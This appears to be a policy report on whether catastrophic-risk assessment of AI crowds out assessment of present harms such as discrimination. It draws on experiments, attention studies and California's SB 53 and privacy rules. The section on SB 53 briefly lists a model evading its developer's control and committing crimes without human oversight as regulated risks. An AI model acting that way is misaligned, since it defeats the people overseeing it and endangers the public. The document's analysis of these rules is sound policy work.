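A competition can fund a better way to check a hiring tool, but its winners don't normally get the pre-release access to a company's most advanced model that the institute had with Mythos 5.2. To take over bias testing without weakening it, another public body would need the same access and staff who could repeat the tests each time a company released a new model.

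## Experiments and attention data on whether one worry displaces another

Some AI developers publish less about bias than they used to, but their reports don't show why. Experiments are better at isolating a cause, because researchers can have one group read about catastrophe and compare its answers with those of a group that read something else. Political scientists have done this to study public concern about AI.

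### Reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across subjects.

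Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might combine two judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment asked for all three ratings. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed these ratings.

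| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
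| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, since a few would look significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh is a 0.42-point fall in how significant people in the second experiment thought present harms would be, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

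The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that fall. Its P-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any real fall among its participants was probably small. But they were all American, whereas half the people in the second experiment were British, so the third can't rule out a fall among British readers.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, which is odd if one is a threat to humanity's survival. A ten-point scale may have the same problem as the five-by-five risk grid, since someone who gives job losses a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

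In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants were ordinary readers who saw five headlines, and years of news coverage could affect people differently. They also rated their concern without having to trade one worry against another. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article's main results are the ratings.

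A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the claim that one worry distracts individuals from another, but that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so they worry less about old threats when a new one appears. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. After the 2008 recession, Weber and another psychologist, Lorraine Whitmarsh, each found that economic worries had displaced concern about climate change, and some people had begun to doubt that the problem was real or serious.

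The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The exception was its seriousness for themselves and their families, where the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

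The topics people discussed changed far more. Evensen and colleagues collected nearly 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% over the next six months.

The climate share was bound to fall somewhat, because new tweets about the pandemic increased the total. But only 1.5% of tweets contained the word "covid", and if nothing else had changed, adding those tweets would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%. Most of the fall must have had another cause. People may have tweeted less about the climate, or much more about lockdowns and other subjects without using the word "covid".

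Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people's worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. The team found support for a finite pool of attention but limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, the psychologist who proposed the finite pool of worry, is a co-author of the paper.

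*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), a poster presenting an earlier version of this work, used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to become more worried about climate change too. When news outlets and Twitter users gave more attention to the pandemic, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging.

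Attention fell even more steeply on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that users in the United States shared or reshared from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020, then recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

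*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of young people's mental health, describes the evidence that one worry displaces another as mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

Findings on attention matter more for impact assessments than findings on worry, because filling in a form takes attention. An assessor can care as much about discrimination as before and still write less about it. Hoes and Gilardi's reassuring result is about worry, so it doesn't rule this out.

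But adding questions to an assessment would probably displace less attention than the pandemic did, since the pandemic closed workplaces and dominated the news for months. Facebook users could also stop discussing climate change altogether, whereas an assessor still has to answer the question about discrimination, even if less carefully. The increase in attention to unemployment suggests that the subject of the new questions matters too. A question about correlated bias, like the one the Berkeley team proposed, might draw an assessor's attention towards discrimination, but a question about engineered pandemics probably wouldn't.

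### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Interest in extinction risk from AI rose suddenly in spring 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. That autumn, Grunewald used five kinds of evidence to check whether present harms had lost attention or money as a result. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on the results. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side of the debate, but described each kind of evidence as weak on its own.

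The first was policy, where members of the US Congress introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered several present harms. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, although the organisers had said that other international and national processes were better places to address present harms. It's also impossible to tell from a list of topics how many officials worked on each one, or for how long.

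Google searches for AI ethics organisations and prominent critics of the industry mostly held steady or rose after the spring. Because all kinds of interest in AI were growing, Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate the effect of interest in extinction separately from that of general interest in AI. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer searches for copyright.

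Grunewald identified copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention. But the estimate for the search term "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.02. For "algorithmic bias" it was +0.2, with an interval that just included zero. These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald acknowledged was unrealistic. For example, a news story that mentioned both extinction and bias could have increased searches for both.

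Researchers and campaigners who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring. Three of them, including Emily Bender, had sudden jumps. Some of the new followers may have been interested in the debate about extinction, in which Bender is a leading sceptic, so the figures don't show that more people were reading about present harms such as wrongly refused benefits.

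The funding figures are more concrete. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Ten American foundations also announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the spring. The increases also can't show how much the groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

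Grunewald last compared the issue to environmental campaigning, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution. Exposure to air pollution has fallen in richer countries while concern about the climate has grown. But exposure might have fallen faster without that concern, and Grunewald drew no firm conclusion.

The data for all five indicators end in late 2023, and none of them covers impact assessments. Grunewald came to think that distraction was the wrong question to argue about, because people who agreed on how large each risk was would soon agree on how much attention it deserved.

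Studies of the news media suggest that existential risks get little coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from six regions by the kinds of AI risk they mentioned. In North America, 50.9% of the articles covered societal risks, 32.9% covered risks to legal rights, and 6.7% covered existential risks. Existential risks had their largest share, 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasize tangible harms, such as misinformation and malicious use, more than academic researchers do.

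A subject that appears in fewer than one in ten articles can't have taken much space from a subject that appears in half of them. But counting articles gives a front-page interview about extinction the same weight as a short item about a biased hiring tool, and policymakers may be more likely to remember the interview.

### Longer forms and later answers

None of the experiments described here on long questionnaires and added items studied people assessing AI systems. The closest evidence comes from household surveys, clinics, drug advertisements and laboratory tasks.

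The surveys show that people answer less fully as an interview goes on. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) randomized the order of questions in interviews in rural Liberia and Malawi that averaged two and a half hours. Each question came early for some people and late for others, so the team could separate fatigue from the difficulty of the question. Being asked a question an hour later made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip it, and reduced the food spending they reported by 25%.

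If fatigue builds up evenly, a gate question that takes one minute would make an assessor at most about 1% more likely to skip a later question. A section that takes half an hour would raise the likelihood by 5% to 32%. These figures are only a rough guide, because an assessor can stop for the day or ask a colleague, and a villager halfway through an interview can't easily do either.

Smaller changes in position also matter. *Are we done yet?*, an experiment in Ghana, varied the order in which respondents described the work of each member of their household. Moving someone back by one place reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. On average the survey missed about one activity in 12, and the losses were greater for women and young people. A Bank of Canada experiment, *I Am So Tired! I Don’t Know What to Do!*, found that people did 5% to 15% worse on financial literacy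 questions at the end of a survey. Drafters who want to protect the questions on discrimination could therefore put them first, though answers about catastrophe may then be worse.

Clinicians are a closer match for assessors because they respond to prompts as part of their job. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians in and around New York who received computer reminders about things like vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a given reminder. They also responded less when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient, but the number of patients they saw made no difference.

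This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to add questions, because it suggests that each new prompt can weaken the response to all the others. Ancker and colleagues suspected that uninformative alerts were part of the cause, and a question about weapons would be uninformative for nearly every benefits system. But they analysed existing records rather than assigning reminders at random, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, even though the team allowed for how ill their patients were. In one contrary result, clinicians who received more drug warnings acted on more of the reminders.

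People may also learn to avoid extra questions. In *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) studied filter questions, which, like gate questions, lead to follow-up questions when the answer is "yes". They ran a telephone survey and checked some answers against official records. When the follow-up questions came immediately after each "yes", people learned to answer "no" to avoid them. People answered more accurately when all the filter questions came first.

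Officials filling in a template with several gate questions could likewise answer them all before seeing what each one triggers. This would help less with officials who already knew from completing the form before. Eckman and colleagues also found that people don't always underreport in this way.

### How a list changes the impression of a harm

An added item can make the other harms look less serious, even if the assessor describes them as carefully as before. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played people a real advertisement for an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version judged the drug's side effects less severe overall, although they remembered more of the major ones.

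The experiments, with about 3,000 Americans in all, covered several drugs and both audio and print. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.285 standard deviations. Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that people average the items on a list instead of adding them up. If someone gives a stroke nine points for severity and a dry mouth two, the average is 5.5, so a drug that causes both seems less severe than one that causes only strokes, even though it is worse.

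Canada's questionnaire would produce a similar dilution in its scores, since a section on which a system scores zero lowers its percentage. Sivanathan and Kakkar's results suggest that readers' judgments might be diluted too. An official who reads about a serious risk of wrongful refusals, followed by ten answers of "no risk" about weapons and loss of control, could conclude that the system is fairly safe. Unlike a minor side effect, a "no" reports no harm, but Sivanathan and Kakkar cite earlier research in which irrelevant information had the same diluting effect.

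When they printed the major side effects in large, bold, red type and the minor ones in ordinary type, people judged the drug as severely as if the minor ones weren't there. A published assessment could similarly put its most serious findings at the top and the "no" answers in an appendix.

How a template divides up the risks may also matter. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* reports experiments in which students and experienced garage mechanics evaluated diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Both groups barely noticed when the researchers left out some of the causes. This supports the safety advocates' case for asking about catastrophes explicitly, because an assessor may not notice if a template omits them.

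The same experiments also give critics a reason for concern. When the researchers split one cause into two branches, people thought it more important. A template with five questions on different catastrophes and one on discrimination could therefore make catastrophe look like the main subject, even if the drafters only wanted to be precise. The EU's code similarly names four severe risks individually but groups all fundamental rights together.

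*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* describes a related bias in how people estimate probabilities. They seem to start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. With four outcomes they would start at 25% each, and with eight at 12.5%. Most AI templates rate each harm separately, so an assessor doesn't have to take probability from discrimination to give some to a cyberattack. But a manager who divides a team's hours among the headings on a form might make the same mistake.

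Researchers could test this directly by adding the extra questions to only some AI assessors' forms. They would need just under 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the average one in the drug experiments. Detecting an effect a third of that size would take nearly nine times as many people. Canada's few completed forms wouldn't be enough, so the researchers would have to recruit officials or students.

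## Separate assessments for everyday and frontier systems

If each extra question makes an assessor a little less careful with the others, drafters can give the catastrophic-risk questions to a different assessor. A screening question on Canada's form would send a few dangerous systems to that assessor. California has gone further, with two separate legal regimes, both completed in September 2025, that have different assessors, questions and readers.

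### California's two regimes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The enacted text, listed in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, summaries of their assessments and the results. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

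The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
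- the model evading the control of its developer or user

Discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy are not on this list.

Developers choose their own methods. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could comply with a thin assessment if it described the assessment truthfully.

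The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the other set of rules under the state's consumer privacy act. The first duties start on 1 January 2026, according to Francis and Gluck (2025) in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*. According to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the triggers for a risk assessment include selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology to make "significant decisions". The regulations define these as decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Model size is irrelevant, so a simple scoring formula can trigger an assessment.

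A company has to complete a risk assessment before it starts a new high-risk use, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The company describes the purpose, the data, the benefits, the harms to consumers and its safeguards. The harms it can consider under California's regulations include unlawful discrimination and economic, physical and psychological harm.

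| | SB 53 | Privacy agency's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Companies covered by the consumer privacy act |
| Trigger | Releasing a new or substantially modified model, or using one internally | A listed use of personal information, such as an automated hiring decision |
| Subject | Weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control | Privacy, discrimination and other harms to consumers |
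| Readers | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The company itself, and regulators on request |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Risk assessments in force; automated-decision rules start on 1 January 2027 |

The public can read more about the catastrophic risks than about the everyday ones. A large developer publishes its framework and summaries on its website, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. Its assessments of models it uses internally are confidential. It sends summaries of them to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office already runs a portal for these summaries and for reports of serious incidents, which it describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

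Under the privacy regulations, a company that assesses a hiring tool sends the agency basic information, such as how many assessments it carried out, with a statement signed by an executive. The first submissions are due by 1 April 2028. The company doesn't have to publish anything, and it has to hand over the full assessment only if the agency or the state attorney general demands it.

The regimes also have different timetables. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first annual report on incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. On the same day, companies must start complying with the automated-decision rules, which include opt-outs and appeals. But they have until the end of 2027 to assess uses of personal information that began before 2026. Anyone who compares the two regimes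 next year will find much more about catastrophes, partly because the deadlines differ.

### A benefits system built on a frontier model

Suppose California's unemployment office buys software that reads claims and denies the weak ones. A contractor built the software on a model from a large AI developer.

The developer has to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon, commit serious crimes by itself or evade control. The developer's answers would be the same if nobody used the model to handle benefits claims. Only the published list of intended uses and restrictions is directly relevant to claimants, because the unemployment office could use it to check whether the developer allows automated decisions about benefits.

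Neither regime requires anyone to assess wrongful refusals. The privacy agency's early fact sheet, CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations*, put the duty on a "business", and AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* classed the draft as applying mainly to the private sector. The final rules have the same limit because the privacy act covers companies, not state agencies. A contractor that only follows the office's instructions would probably not have the duty either. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act takes roughly the opposite approach, covering public authorities but few private companies.

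Other state rules could help. Assembly Bill 302 of 2023 requires California to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies use. The unemployment system would belong in that inventory, but listing a system takes much less work than finding out whom it wrongly refuses. The state's procurement rules for generative AI may fill part of the gap.

The result changes if a private employer uses the same software to decide its workers' sick pay. The privacy rules cover decisions about pay and other employment benefits, so the employer would have to do a risk assessment first. It might then discover that the software refuses more claims from older workers. But the rules cover these decisions only when technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it. If a manager properly reviews every refusal, the employer may not have to assess the software on that ground.

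The table shows what each organisation would have to examine.

| Possible harm | Developer | State office | Private employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly refuses claims | No | No | Yes |
| An outsider steals claimants' medical records | No | No | Yes |
| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes | No | No |
| The model carries out a billion-dollar cyberattack by itself | Yes | No | Only the danger to its own data |
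| Wrongful refusals across the state contribute to 60 deaths | No | No | Only among its own workers |

The regimes hardly duplicate each other. They come closest on cyberattacks, where the developer examines what its model could do to other people's computers and the employer examines how well it protects its own records. Manatt mentions a third check, the annual independent security audits that the privacy rules also introduce. All three checks could concern the same attack, but each covers a different weakness.

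The last row of the table is the most troubling. Its 60 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the refusals involve no weapon, no crime by the model and no loss of control, and they wouldn't happen in a single incident. The act therefore doesn't treat a disaster made up of many ordinary wrong decisions as a catastrophic risk, however many people it kills.

Some unusual systems fall outside both regimes for another reason. A specialised model that designs proteins might help someone make a toxin, but SB 53 doesn't cover it because it isn't general-purpose, and the privacy rules don't cover it if it uses no personal information. The Berkeley team's screening stage, called triage, could catch such a system because it depends on what the system might do, not on how much computing its developer used.

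### One statute in South Korea and one checklist in Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, contains both kinds of duty. Article 32 requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Other articles cover "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending, healthcare and access to public services. Providers of these systems must have a risk management plan and human supervision, but Article 35 only requires them to try to assess the effect on fundamental rights in advance.

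A single statute can therefore still produce two assessments, and in South Korea the assessment of rights has less legal force. That is dilution only if legislators weakened it to make room for the duties on large systems, and the statute's wording can't show whether they did. Putting both duties under one law does have an advantage over California's approach, although one ministry has to divide its budget between them. When a benefits system is built on a very large model, the same ministry deals with the developer's safety duties and the provider's duties to the public, so it is better placed to notice a harm that neither company has examined.

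Australia's policy covers government agencies, which California's privacy rules leave out. The policy took effect in December 2025 and gives agencies until 15 December 2026 to meet its impact assessment requirement. Agencies can meet it by using an official tool in which they assess a system against the country's AI Ethics Principles, according to the Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025).

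The tool does begin with a short screening stage. Officials tick each of the policy's criteria that applies to their system, according to *Basic information*, the Australian Government's guide to the tool's first section. According to a summary by ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for technology workers, a system is covered if its failure or misuse could cause "more than insignificant harm", or if it influences administrative decisions, affects the public without human review, or uses sensitive or classified data. An unemployment system would meet at least two of these criteria.

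The first criterion covers more systems than Canada's form, which applies only to systems involved in administrative decisions. An Australian agency that used AI to manage a dam would have to assess it even if the system made no decisions about individuals. But the criterion sets the same low threshold for every kind of harm. The dam system and a chatbot that gives bad tax advice would both meet it and get the same assessment. Australia's checklist determines only whether a system needs an assessment, while a gate question about mass casualties would also determine who should do it.

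An earlier version began instead with a "threshold assessment" in which officials weighed the AI system against alternatives that didn't use AI, according to *DTA pilots AI assurance framework with select depts., agencies*, a report by FST Media. Making this comparison early is useful because an agency that keeps its existing method avoids both the present harms and the catastrophic risks of the AI system.

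### What the White House audits will check

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team makes sure they operate, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

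The auditors will examine only those controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems. Neither Mascellino's account nor Deutscher's, in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), mentions discrimination, privacy or wrongful decisions. A company could ask its auditor to check for bias, but the commitments, as the two accounts describe them, don't require this.

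The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

These audits probably won't divert much of the companies' effort from present harms. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and a firm that checks safeguards against hacking wouldn't otherwise have spent its time on hiring tools. The effect on customers is a bigger worry. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) warns that customers might mistake an audit's limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside its scope. The unemployment office could read that an independent auditor had approved the model's safeguards and decide not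 to test it for bias.

Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The warning is still sound, since the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Desai wants audit reports to state their scope and limits clearly. Adding a line at the top saying that the auditor did not examine discrimination would take almost no effort.

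### Whether splitting the work protects present harms

The strongest argument for separate assessments is that they save assessors effort. The owner of a hiring tool in California never sees a question about pandemics, so the question can't tire the assessor or lower a score. Separate forms avoid both problems for nearly every organisation that uses AI, because few companies train models above SB 53's threshold.

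Separate assessments can also be assigned to people with the right skills, such as knowledge of viruses for frontier systems and of employment law for everyday ones. Desai makes a similar point about auditors. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals understand internal controls, but neither group is necessarily qualified to assess every part of a system.

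Separate assessments protect the assessor's time better than the regulator's. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation according to the National Law Review, and can also bring cases under the privacy act. A lawyer in that office who spends six months on an AI developer's misleading safety report can't spend that time on a case about a biased hiring tool. So work on catastrophic risks could still take attention from present harms, even if the two assessments share no questions.

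The privacy agency has some protection against this. The ballot measure that created it in 2020 guarantees it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the agency can enforce its own rules without the attorney general. The legislature would find it hard to divert that money to work on frontier models. Few regulators elsewhere have a similar guarantee, so a country that copied California's two regimes without one could end up properly enforcing only one of them.

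It isn't obvious which regime would get more attention. Catastrophic risks get more headlines, and developers' public reports give journalists and campaigners something to check. But a penalty for one SB 53 violation can't exceed 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the privacy agency has many more companies to investigate. The best evidence will be the numbers of investigations, penalties and staff under each regime, but there will be little of it before 2028, when companies first report to the privacy agency. If privacy enforcement fell while SB 53 cases rose, that would be a warning sign, particularly if lawyers had moved from one to the other.

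Another objection is that small harms can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose 3,000 employers with 1,000 workers each use payroll software built on the same model, and a flaw underpays every worker by $30 a month. Each employer's assessor might reasonably treat the flaw as minor. Over a year, the workers together lose about $1.08 billion, which is above SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage. The developer still has no duty to consider the loss, because it didn't come from a single incident of a listed kind.

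The privacy agency could find such a pattern by demanding the full assessments from employers that use the same model and adding up the results. It would first need to know which model each employer uses, and the basic information that companies submit doesn't include this. Adding a line for the model's name would fix the problem with little extra work for anyone. Legislators could also amend SB 53 to require developers to report how many organisations use their models for significant decisions, which a developer can estimate more easily than any single customer can.

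Any split also depends on where legislators draw the line, which can become outdated. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. No equivalent review covers the gap in assessments of everyday systems, where a state office can refuse thousands of people with a system that neither regime requires it to assess. Closing that gap would mean extending the privacy agency's questions to public bodies, without changing the catastrophic-risk duties.
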